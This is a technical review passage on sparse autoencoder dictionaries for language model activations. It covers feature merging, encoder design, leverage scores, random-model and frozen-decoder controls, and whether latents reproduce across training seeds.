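In the limit, an optimal dictionary needs only one latent for each ray from the decoder bias through an activation. Activations closer to the bias than $\lambda$, which sets the penalty's weight, need no latent. When the penalty is weak, the bias is the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Each decoder vector then points from the bias toward an actual activation. Clusters in such a dictionary are clusters of activations, and the dictionary no longer separates the features that produced them.

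Real dictionaries are much too narrow to reach this limit, but widening them further moves them toward it. Dorrell proves that adding a latent can lower the loss whenever the reconstruction error on some token has a norm greater than $\lambda$. For an SAE with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, Dorrell puts $\lambda$ at about 2.3, while the errors have a standard deviation of about 3 along their largest directions alone. More latents would therefore lower the loss further, so splitting was still incomplete at that width.

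### Do real SAEs satisfy the conditions?

Dorrell tested this same SAE, which was trained on layer 8 residual stream activations from the web corpus OpenWebText. Among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, no pair violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations. The joint condition also held for every set of up to 100 latents that Dorrell tried, though these were only a small share of the possible sets.

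The same SAE produced no violations among pairs on English Wikipedia, but it did on less familiar text (French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code). One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fired so widely that it was active every time a latent for "as" and "like" fired. On OpenWebText, the "as" and "like" latent fires almost entirely on tokens where the foreign-word latent is off, so the strict hierarchy came from moving the SAE to new data.

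Dorrell also applied the SAE to other layers of GPT-2. Layer 4 produced 146 violations and layer 6 produced 22, while the neighbouring layers 7 and 9 produced none. Layer 10 produced only three, but there the SAE reconstructed the activations worse than a constant vector would have, so counting violations can miss a severe mismatch between an SAE and its input.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the objective shaped the dictionary. A latent that fires on 0.5% of Dorrell's 65,000 tokens has about 325 activations. If a broader latent also fires on all but one of those tokens, the pair will normally pass. It would be more informative to compare how often narrow latents fire inside broad ones with the rate expected from a direct description of the text. For example, one could check a latent for words starting with S against every such word in a corpus to see which ones it misses.

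Dorrell's theory also covers L1 penalties and ideal codes, whereas Gemma Scope's SAEs use a different penalty and compute their codes with a simple encoder. The species example still applies under Gemma Scope's penalty, but the exact inequality does not.

### How the encoder changes the cosines

In an ideal code, each latent has to take account of what the others have already explained. For decoder vectors of length one, the activations satisfy a rule of the form

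$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(d_i\cdot x - \sum_{j\ne i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,f_j - \theta_i\Big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is a threshold. The activations appear on both sides, so solving this usually takes several rounds of computation. A standard SAE computes all its latents in one pass. According to Dorrell, one pass can reach the ideal code if no two decoder vectors have a positive cosine, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ such vectors. For Gemma 2 2B that is 4,608, and even the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384.

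One pass is still enough in the animal example. The dog latent can use the encoder vector $\sqrt2\,b_1$, which gives the right activation for a dog and zero for a cat, and the cat latent can likewise use $\sqrt2\,b_2$. A latent for other animals can use $a-b_1-b_2$, which gives 1 for an unnamed animal and 0 for dogs and cats. The dog and cat encoder vectors are then perpendicular, although their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Merging can therefore create similar decoder vectors without the encoder overlap that might explain part of the match between lobes and geometry.

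Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested several SAE designs on artificial data with a known correct answer. The data contained 20 features in a two-level tree. Three of the 11 parents had three children each, and a child could be active only when its parent was. In the simplest version, all the feature directions were perpendicular.

The ReLU SAE and BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents, both aligned child latents with their parents. Both also underestimated the parent's activation when a child was active, as absorption predicts. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, so the effect does not depend on one. Its average budget of 1.36 active latents matched the true average, but merging would still have helped on batches with more active features than usual, because it frees part of the budget.

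Costa and colleagues compared these designs with their own MP-SAE, which chooses latents one at a time by a method called matching pursuit:

1. Set the remainder $r$ equal to the activation vector.
2. Find the latent whose decoder vector has the largest dot product with $r$.
3. Add that latent's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from $r$.
4. Repeat with the new remainder.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the decoder vector just used. A latent with almost the same direction then has a small dot product with the remainder, so the encoder is unlikely to choose it next. MP-SAE exactly recovered the perpendicular tree, and also recovered a version in which siblings had a cosine of 0.3. An SAE can therefore fit these inputs without aligning children with parents. But MP-SAE had no sparsity target and kept adding latents until the remainder was small, so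 the comparison changed both the encoder and the reward for merging.

Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on four image models, with 25 times as many latents as dimensions. In the standard designs, the cosines between decoder vectors were sharply peaked at zero. MP-SAE produced a broader distribution that included closely aligned latents, but the latents it selected for the same input were less similar to each other than those the standard designs selected. They conclude that the standard encoders push decoder vectors towards being perpendicular, whereas MP-SAE allows similar ones that do not fire together.

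The peak at zero is compatible with the species example, because a plot of all the cosines can hide clusters. If 16,384 latents formed clusters of 32, with a cosine of 0.5 between latents in the same cluster, only 0.2% of pairs would belong to the same cluster. Random vectors also give a sharp peak at zero, so the peak alone does not show that the encoder pushed latents apart. The difference between designs is better evidence, because the SAEs produced different distributions of cosines from the same activations.

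Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, trace such differences to the region of activation space in which a latent can fire. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from the others. A TopK latent fires only if it outranks most other latents, so its region depends on its competitors and is made up of high-dimensional pyramids. This suits concepts that differ in angle. However, TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which is a poor fit if some concepts need one dimension and others need several. Hindupur and colleagues report that SAEs missed concepts that did not meet their assumptions. A curved concept adds a further complication, because many latents can tile it, each covering a small stretch, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026)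 describe in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*

Because Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU throughout, its encoder design alone can't explain why one layer's spectrum is steeper than another's, but it could cause patterns that appear at every layer.

### Is a cluster created by the objective false?

A cluster that the objective creates can still reflect a real similarity in the model's activations. In the animal example, the activations for dogs and cats already have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain $a$, and the SAE copies this similarity into its decoder vectors. A reader can correctly infer that the model represents dogs and cats as related, but would be wrong to infer that it does so with two basic features that have similar directions. The model has three basic features, and they are perpendicular.

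Some evidence suggests that models do build concepts this way. Muchane and colleagues based their hierarchical SAE on research by Park and colleagues, who found that a category has one direction for membership and a separate low-dimensional space for its members. The test with nonsense categories produced the same shapes, which weakens the geometric evidence. But the hierarchical SAE learned sensible groups, such as a broad latent for marriage with narrower ones for divorce and engagement. Its better reconstruction is weaker evidence, because part of the gain may come from the extra latents attached to each broad one.

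If the animal feature never appears without a species and the two parts always have the same relative strength, the activations are identical under both descriptions, and no analysis of them can tell which is right. In less extreme cases, the two descriptions make different predictions:

| Observation | The SAE merged perpendicular features | The model has basic features with similar directions |
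| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations on which one species latent fires, after subtracting other latents | Spread over a plane, as the shared and specific parts vary separately | Lie along one line |
| A design that gives less reward for merging, trained on the same activations | The shared part gets its own latent, and the others move apart | The latents stay close together |
| Adding only the shared direction to the model's activations | The model behaves as if the text mentioned an unspecified animal | No consistent effect |

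Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE partly supports merging. It broke many decoder vectors into meaningful shared parts, but it did not show that the model uses those parts separately.

Changing the SAE design can also mislead, because every design has its own bias. When siblings in the artificial tree had a true cosine of 0.9, MP-SAE no longer recovered them and used a single child latent for each parent. A cluster that disappears under MP-SAE could therefore have been real. The intervention in the last row avoids this problem because it tests the model directly. It still requires a good estimate of the shared direction, preferably from labelled text rather than the dictionary under test.

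## Does the structure disappear when the model or the dictionary is random?

To find out whether an SAE's training procedure creates structure by itself, researchers have trained SAEs on untrained language models. They have also used normal language models but kept the dictionary's directions at random values. On an untrained model, one measure of unevenness in the dictionary falls almost to the level of random vectors. Standard scores for the latents' interpretability or usefulness often change much less. None of these experiments directly measured crystals, lobes or the eigenvalue spectrum.

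### What each control removes

Li and colleagues compared real dictionaries with random vectors. That control removes the text, the language model and the SAE all at once, so a difference doesn't show which of the three caused it. The two newer controls keep more of the original process:

| Control | Real text | Trained language model | Trained encoder | Trained decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
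| Random vectors | No | No | No | No |
| SAE on an untrained model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An untrained model has the same architecture as the original but random weights. It still turns text into activation vectors, and each token still enters the network as the same vector every time. The SAE trains on these activations in the usual way. Any structure that remains must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE.

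With a frozen decoder, the encoder learns when each latent should fire, but the decoder vectors stay at their random initial values. Their arrangement therefore can't reflect anything the SAE learned. The latents can still learn to fire in ways that depend on their random directions, which matters for the lobes.

### Leverage and cross-talk

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured how evenly a dictionary spreads its latents over the available dimensions. They start from the problem of reading one latent off an activation vector with a dot product. Choose a readout vector $g$ with $g \cdot d_i = 1$, so that latent $i$ is read at full strength. Any other active latent $j$ adds an error of $g \cdot d_j$, called cross-talk. The sum of the squared errors over all other latents is

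$$\sum_{j\neq i}(g\cdot d_j)^2 = g^\top Q\,g - 1, \qquad Q = \sum_{j=1}^m d_j d_j^\top$$

The best choice of $g$ is proportional to $Q^{-1}d_i$, and it leaves cross-talk of

$$\frac{1}{h_i} - 1, \qquad h_i = d_i^\top Q^{-1} d_i$$

The latent's leverage, $h_i$, is low if the latent points in directions that many other decoder vectors share, and a latent with low leverage is harder to interpret.

The leverages of all $m$ latents always add up to the number of dimensions $n$, so their mean is $n/m$ in every dictionary of a given shape. The average of $1/h_i$ is smallest when all the leverages are equal. Dividing a dictionary's average cross-talk by this minimum gives a score:

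$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - 1}{\frac{m}{n} - 1}$$

The score is 1 if every latent has the same leverage and higher otherwise. Suppose a dictionary has 36,864 latents in 576 dimensions, with half of them lying in 192 dimensions and the other half in the remaining 384. If each half is evenly spread within its own space, the leverages are 1/96 for the first half and 1/48 for the second, and the score is 1.127.

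Borobia and colleagues show that random vectors score almost exactly 1, because their leverages are nearly equal. A dictionary made of 64 copies of the same set of perpendicular vectors also scores almost exactly 1, although no readout could distinguish the copies. Researchers had taken scores close to 1 as a sign that training finds an efficient arrangement, but such scores mean that the latents are evenly spread, which can also be true of a dictionary that is not useful.

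### Forty decoder matrices

Borobia and colleagues computed the score for 40 published matrices, with all vectors scaled to length one. Twenty-four are decoders of SAEs trained on Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 models. The other 16 are MLP weights from a small language model, LFM2.5-350M. Each vector in these 16 is one neuron's output direction, so they are evidence about language models rather than SAEs.

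All 40 published matrices scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, while random vectors of matching shapes scored at most 1.0005. The best possible linear readout therefore has up to 20% more cross-talk for a real dictionary than for a random one.

Width made little difference to the score. Three dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, all scored about 1.07, even though their leverage dispersion (the standard deviation of the leverages divided by their mean) rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The score averages reciprocals, so it depends mostly on the latents with the lowest leverage, and dispersion can rise among the others without affecting it much.

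The score varied more with depth. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.08 at layer 4, 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. This resembles Gemma's eigenvalue spectrum, which is steepest in the middle layers, but not all the other model families followed this pattern.

### The same SAE recipe on an untrained model

Random vectors can't show whether the unevenness comes from the language model or from fitting an SAE, but comparing SAEs from a trained and an untrained model can. The research group EleutherAI had trained and released SAEs for SmolLM2-135M and for a randomly initialised copy of it, using the same recipe and data, at ten layers each. The last column of the table divides the untrained model's excess over 1 by the trained model's excess.

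| Layer | Score, trained model | Score, untrained model | Untrained excess ÷ trained excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0512 | 1.0038 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.0105 | 1.0045 | 43% |
| 6 | 1.0216 | 1.0057 | 26% |
| 9 | 1.0207 | 1.0061 | 29% |
| 12 | 1.0302 | 1.0063 | 21% |
| 15 | 1.1160 | 1.0063 | 5% |
| 18 | 1.1351 | 1.0064 | 5% |
| 21 | 1.0253 | 1.0063 | 25% |
| 24 | 1.0355 | 1.0065 | 18% |
| 27 | 1.0319 | 1.0065 | 20% |

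The untrained model's dictionary scored lower than the trained model's at every layer. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess comes from what the model learned rather than from fitting an SAE. At layers 15 and 18, where the trained model's scores are highest, the untrained model shows almost none of the excess.

However, the dictionaries fitted to an untrained model are less even than random vectors. Their leverage dispersion was between 0.060 and 0.078, compared with 0.007 for random vectors of the same shape and 0.005 to 0.020 across all the random codes. Fitting an SAE therefore produces some unevenness even when the model is untrained, and at layer 3 this is more than two fifths of the excess found in the trained model.

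The result also rests on a single pair of models, the only such pair that Borobia and colleagues knew of. Trained models can also score within the untrained range, as the dictionary for the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B did at 1.0055, although it has a different shape and recipe. Dead latents count towards $Q$ even though they don't affect anything the SAE computes. If the dictionaries for the two versions of SmolLM2 have different numbers of dead latents, that could explain part of the gap. Repeating the calculation with only the latents that fire would show whether it does.

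The comparison shows that the unevenness requires a trained model, but even a perfectly clean gap between the trained and untrained models would not rule out the SAE's training objective as a cause. An untrained model has not learned hierarchical features such as "animal" and "dog", so its SAE has much less to merge. The untrained model's dictionaries could therefore score close to 1 even if merging caused all the unevenness in the trained model's dictionaries.

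Training does not make leverage uneven in every network. Borobia and colleagues also trained small networks on sparse, independent inputs, with a loss based on the fourth power of the error. These networks scored 1.0006 or less, closer to 1 than random vectors of the same shape. Networks trained with an ordinary squared loss scored 18 to 32, but mainly because their vectors differed in length. Normalised decoder vectors all have the same length. One possible reason real dictionaries behave differently is that features of text are not independent.

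### Why leverage doesn't test the spectrum

Leverage is almost unrelated to the power law or the lobes, so these results don't show that either one also disappears in an untrained model.

Suppose we apply the same invertible linear map $A$ to every vector in the cloud. Each $d_i$ becomes $Ad_i$, and $Q$ becomes $AQA^\top$. The new leverage of latent $i$ is

$$(Ad_i)^\top (AQA^\top)^{-1}(Ad_i) = d_i^\top A^\top A^{-\top} Q^{-1} A^{-1} A\, d_i = h_i$$

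so nothing changes. But $A$ can stretch a round cloud along any axes by any amounts, which gives it any spectrum without a zero eigenvalue. Two clouds with the same leverages can therefore have completely different spectra.

Scaling the stretched vectors back to length one does change their leverage, but only slightly. It divides each leverage by roughly the vector's squared length, so the dispersion that it adds to a round random cloud is about the relative spread of those squared lengths:

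$$\sqrt{2\Big(\sum_j p_j^2 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the variance along axis $j$. For a cloud with the spectrum fitted to Gemma's layer 12, this is about 0.03, and the score would be about 1.001. A cloud could thus have a power-law spectrum as steep as any Li and colleagues reported and still have a score that looks random.

A steep power-law spectrum could by itself explain the small excess in the untrained SmolLM2. By the same formula, a stretched random cloud in 576 dimensions whose eigenvalues fall with a slope of −0.6 would have a dispersion of about 0.076, close to the highest values in the untrained dictionaries. That slope is within the range measured in Gemma's dictionaries. However, a flat spectrum with some other irregularity could also explain the excess.

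### Why leverage doesn't test the lobes

Leverage also doesn't depend on a vector's sign, because replacing $d_i$ with $-d_i$ changes neither $h_i$ nor $Q$. We can therefore make the lobes match the geometry perfectly without affecting the score. For example, we can label half the latents in a random dictionary "code" and the other half "prose", pick any direction $a$, and reverse every code vector that points away from $a$ and every prose vector that points towards it. A classifier can then identify every latent's lobe from the sign of $a \cdot d_i$, although every leverage is unchanged.

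The score therefore detects whether some latents are more crowded than others after we allow for the overall stretch of the cloud. In the example with 576 dimensions, half the latents were crowded into a third of the space and the score was 1.127, close to the scores at layers 15 and 18 of the trained SmolLM2. Many other arrangements would give the same score. The SmolLM2 comparison is good evidence that such crowding depends on a trained model, but it doesn't show which latents are crowded together or whether their meanings are related.

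### Interpretable latents in random transformers

An SAE trained on a random model can still have latents that are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of them:

- the model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
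- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors with which tokens enter and leave the network) left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token never entered as the same vector twice.

They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from text on which the latent fired. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the description. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

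For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automatic interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

The latents themselves differed, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In the randomised models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. A latent that fires only on the word "bridge" is easy to describe, so it can get a high score even if the model has learned nothing about bridges.

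Random networks can have such latents because text is already sparse at the input. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse code, then multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the sparse code, so an SAE may still be able to recover the code. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect explains their results.

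This may also explain why the untrained SmolLM2 scored close to 1. If most latents in its dictionaries respond to single tokens, as in the randomised Pythia models, their decoder vectors would be close to a transformed set of the model's token embeddings. Those embeddings are random vectors, which have nearly equal leverage, and multiplying them all by an invertible matrix would leave their leverages unchanged. Counting the different tokens each SmolLM2 latent responds to would show whether most respond to only one.

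### Dictionaries with frozen directions

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer where Li and colleagues found lobes. One version froze the decoder vectors at random directions. A "soft-frozen" version let them move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting directions at 0.8 or above. A third version froze the encoder and trained the decoder.

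These baselines scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. A third measure, causal editing, swaps latent values between two inputs to test, for example, whether values taken from "Tokyo" can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

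The headline figures come from different baselines, and none of the baselines matched the trained SAE on everything. These are the results for one SAE design with an average of 160 active latents:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, directions matched to the activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
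| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. "Almost match" is therefore too generous for some of the scores, though fair for others.

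These results are compatible with the leverage results because interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when and how strongly a latent fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so it can score well on both even if its decoder vectors are completely random. Causal editing also depends on the decoder, because changing a latent changes the model's activations along that latent's decoder vector. SAEs with fully frozen decoders did much worse on causal editing.

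The soft-frozen decoder did well on causal editing, but its geometry can be far from random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has 36% of its squared length in other directions. If that part pointed the same way for a whole group of latents, any two of them would have a cosine of about 0.36, more than 17 standard deviations above the average for random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Lobes can form with far less movement, since the shift of 1/48 that makes two lobes of random vectors separable leaves each vector with a cosine of about 0.9998 to its starting direction.

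Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming close to any particular feature direction. Their calculation applies to individual features and does not rule out a weak pattern shared by thousands of latents. The soft-frozen baseline therefore can't replace a fully frozen one as a control for lobes or the spectrum.

They chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing how little the decoder vectors moved early in normal training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder vectors were still close to their starting directions. Early reconstruction gains therefore did not require large changes in direction, so the finished dictionary could partly reflect where the vectors started.

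### An uneven spectrum before any training

Korznikov and colleagues initialized some dictionaries by estimating the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from 100,000 tokens, drawing each decoder vector from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance, and scaling it to length one. This method uses no information about individual features, but the resulting cloud of vectors is longest in the directions where the activations vary most. Its eigenvalue spectrum matches that of the activations from the start, apart from the effects of rescaling and random sampling.

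If the activations have a power-law spectrum, a random dictionary of this kind will have one too. The covariance of the activations would then be enough to produce the power law, without any special arrangement of concepts. Korznikov and colleagues don't report the spectra of these dictionaries. The Gemma Scope SAEs started from ordinary random directions, but their training may have done little more than match the covariance.

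Frozen decoders with uniformly random directions explained 43% of the variance, while those with directions matched to the covariance explained 57%. Since neither decoder was trained, the gain came from placing more vectors where the activations vary most. Minimizing reconstruction error alone therefore favors an uneven spectrum, which supports the explanation in *Into the Rabbit Hull*.

Li and colleagues reported that the decoder spectra fall more steeply than the activation spectra. A covariance-matched random dictionary should have nearly the same spectrum as the activations, so by their figures the real dictionaries' spectra are also steeper than this baseline's, and covariance alone would not explain the difference. But the fitted slope can understate how uneven the activations are, so comparing the real dictionary directly with a covariance-matched one would be a fairer test.

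### The missing experiment

Borobia and colleagues measured leverage, Heap and colleagues measured description scores and the spread of activations over tokens, and Korznikov and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks. To learn whether the structures that Li and colleagues described appear in the same controls, researchers would have to measure them there.

Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is the obvious place to run these controls. One SAE would train on the normal model, one on a model with all its weights redrawn, and one on a model that keeps only its trained embeddings. Two more would train on the normal model with frozen decoders, one with uniformly random directions and one with directions matched to the covariance. All five should have the same width, L0 and training text. The table shows what finding each structure in each control would mean.

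| Control | Lobes match the geometry | Steep spectrum | Parallelograms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model with all weights random | Text, architecture and SAE are enough | Text, architecture and SAE are enough | Text, architecture and SAE are enough |
| Random model with trained embeddings | Trained word vectors are enough | Trained word vectors are enough | Trained word vectors are enough |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | Learned directions are not necessary | Impossible by design | Only by chance |
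| Frozen decoder, matched to covariance | Learned directions are not necessary | Covariance is enough | Only by chance |

The second row matters because word embeddings can already contain clusters and parallelograms from co-occurrence. If the structures appear in that row but not in the fully random model, the later layers did not have to learn them.

The lobes could plausibly survive several of these controls. In an untrained model, attention layers still mix information from earlier tokens into each activation vector. Code and prose use different tokens, so their activations could differ throughout a document even though the model has learned nothing about either.

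With a frozen random decoder, about half of the latents will by chance have a positive component along the direction in which activations on code differ from activations on prose. If their encoder vectors resemble their decoder vectors, these latents will fire more readily on code and may end up in the same lobe. A classifier could then predict the lobes from entirely random decoder vectors. The real dictionary beats random vectors by 74 standard deviations, but that does not rule out this encoder effect.

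The comparison of lobes should use the raw adjusted mutual information and classifier accuracy, not their distance from chance in standard deviations. It should also match latents by how often they fire, since a random model may have a different mix of rare and frequent latents. The comparison of spectra should report the slopes near rank 10 and near rank 100 separately, along with the share of variance on the longest axes. The parallelogram test should use known word pairs from relations that were not used to fit any projection, because a search over all pairs returned mostly noise even in the real dictionary.

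None of this takes much compute by the standards of the field. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single GPU to train each SAE on 500 million tokens, so five would take about two and a half days. Computing the spectrum of the paired SmolLM2 dictionaries requires no training, because the decoders are public. Computing leverage already involves the matrix $Q$, and its eigenvalues divided by $m$ are the eigenvalue spectrum, as long as the mean decoder vector is close to zero.

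## Does the same structure return with another seed, size or model?

The lobes that Li and colleagues described come from a single SAE. The simplest way to check them is to train the SAE again with a new random seed, which changes only its starting weights. If the lobes change with the seed, they can't be attributed to the language model alone. Even if they return, they may come from the text or the training procedure rather than the model, since all the runs share these too. For example, a cluster that the SAE creates by merging features should return in every run, because merging lowers the loss.

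### Matching latents between two runs

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so comparing two runs requires matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

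A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two "shared" latents can still differ noticeably. But chance can't produce such a match, because among 32,768 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

Two SAEs of that size, trained on a feedforward layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Comparing more seeds increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

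Some unmatched latents are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore lack interpretable latents that another run would learn.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so dictionaries of the same shape probably began with identical decoder vectors. As a result, nobody can use Gemma Scope alone to test whether its geometry depends on the seed. The shared seed can't explain why the spectrum is steeper at layer 12 than at layer 0, however.

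The share of latents that match across seeds varies widely between models. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, compared pairs of seeds on several models and kinds of text, and found that 52 to 54% of latents matched for GPT-2 but only 9 to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the SAEs on just 100 to 150 million tokens, so some latents may not have converged.

### A score for each latent

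*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* replaces the overall share with a score for each latent. The main experiment trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. The score of a latent in one SAE is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to the latent's own is at least 0.7. The paper calls a latent stable if its score is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

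The average score was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs typically shared three quarters of their latents. That is far above the 42% for Pythia, but these SAEs differ from the Pythia ones in model, layer and width, and this score doesn't include the encoder. The matching algorithm probably matters little, since one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result.

Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this, the experimenters switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Even so, losing the unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than losing the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents used the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (39% against 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% against 32%). Many unstable latents seem to respond to fragments of words, such as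 "Tro" at the start of a word.

The experiment also covered other models and widths. Each cell gives the share of unstable latents, then the share of stable ones.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8% / 45% | 7% / 44% | 5% / 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6% / 51% | 10% / 57% | 47% / 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1% / 56% | 1% / 55% | 2% / 48% |

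The last row is the most relevant to the lobes, because Li and colleagues used the same layer and a dictionary of 16,384 latents. In that row, more than half of the latents returned in nearly every run, and almost none appeared in only one. These are TopK SAEs, whereas Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, but JumpReLU was usually at least as stable on GPT-2. The low figure for Llama should therefore not be applied to Gemma. The jump for the widest Pythia dictionary may come from dead latents, which would keep nearly random directions, though the paper doesn't test this.

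When the experimenters trained the same SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply. The SAE procedure and the text are therefore not enough to make individual latents return.

### Unstable latents, stable subspaces

If a latent doesn't return, its direction may still lie in a part of the space that every run covers with different latents. To see how many dimensions a group of latents occupies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses the effective rank:

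$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Here the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of the group's decoder vectors. They measure how far the group extends along each of its main directions. A group spread equally over $r$ directions has an effective rank of $r$.

In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the effective rank was 0.80 to 0.81 of the maximum for stable latents and 0.59 to 0.65 for unstable ones. The two groups were the same size, which matters because smaller groups have a lower effective rank. Even 768 random vectors drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction would reach only about 0.80.

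That ratio is only a rough baseline, because the groups compared were not exactly this large. The unstable latents are "lower-rank" only in a relative sense, since they still spread over about 450 to 500 dimensions.

The subspace itself returned across runs, since the main directions of one run's unstable latents captured another run's unstable latents almost as well as they captured their own. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors worked nearly as well on another SAE.

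A small artificial example shows how this can happen. It used activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for the plane returned in only about a quarter of runs. A plane containing 20 directions can be divided up in many ways, and each run divided it differently. The example doesn't show that this mechanism accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

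### Crowded latents return more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with many close neighbours were more reliable across runs. They had expected the opposite, since a run could divide a crowded region in many ways. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and measured crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

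In pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, ranking by crowding alone put the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency and 50% for guessing. Crowded latents might simply be more likely to have something nearby in any other dictionary, so Lim and colleagues rotated the second dictionary at random. This kept its shape but destroyed the correspondence, and the prediction fell to chance. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

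This is compatible with unstable latents occupying fewer dimensions, because a few hundred perpendicular vectors can fill a low-dimensional subspace without any having a close neighbour. The result suggests that tight clusters tend to survive a change of seed, which is encouraging for neighbourhood maps. But it doesn't show whether the clusters come from the model or from merging, because both would favour the same clusters in every run.

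### Does more training data help?

Longer training makes latents more reproducible, but some remain unstable. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly.

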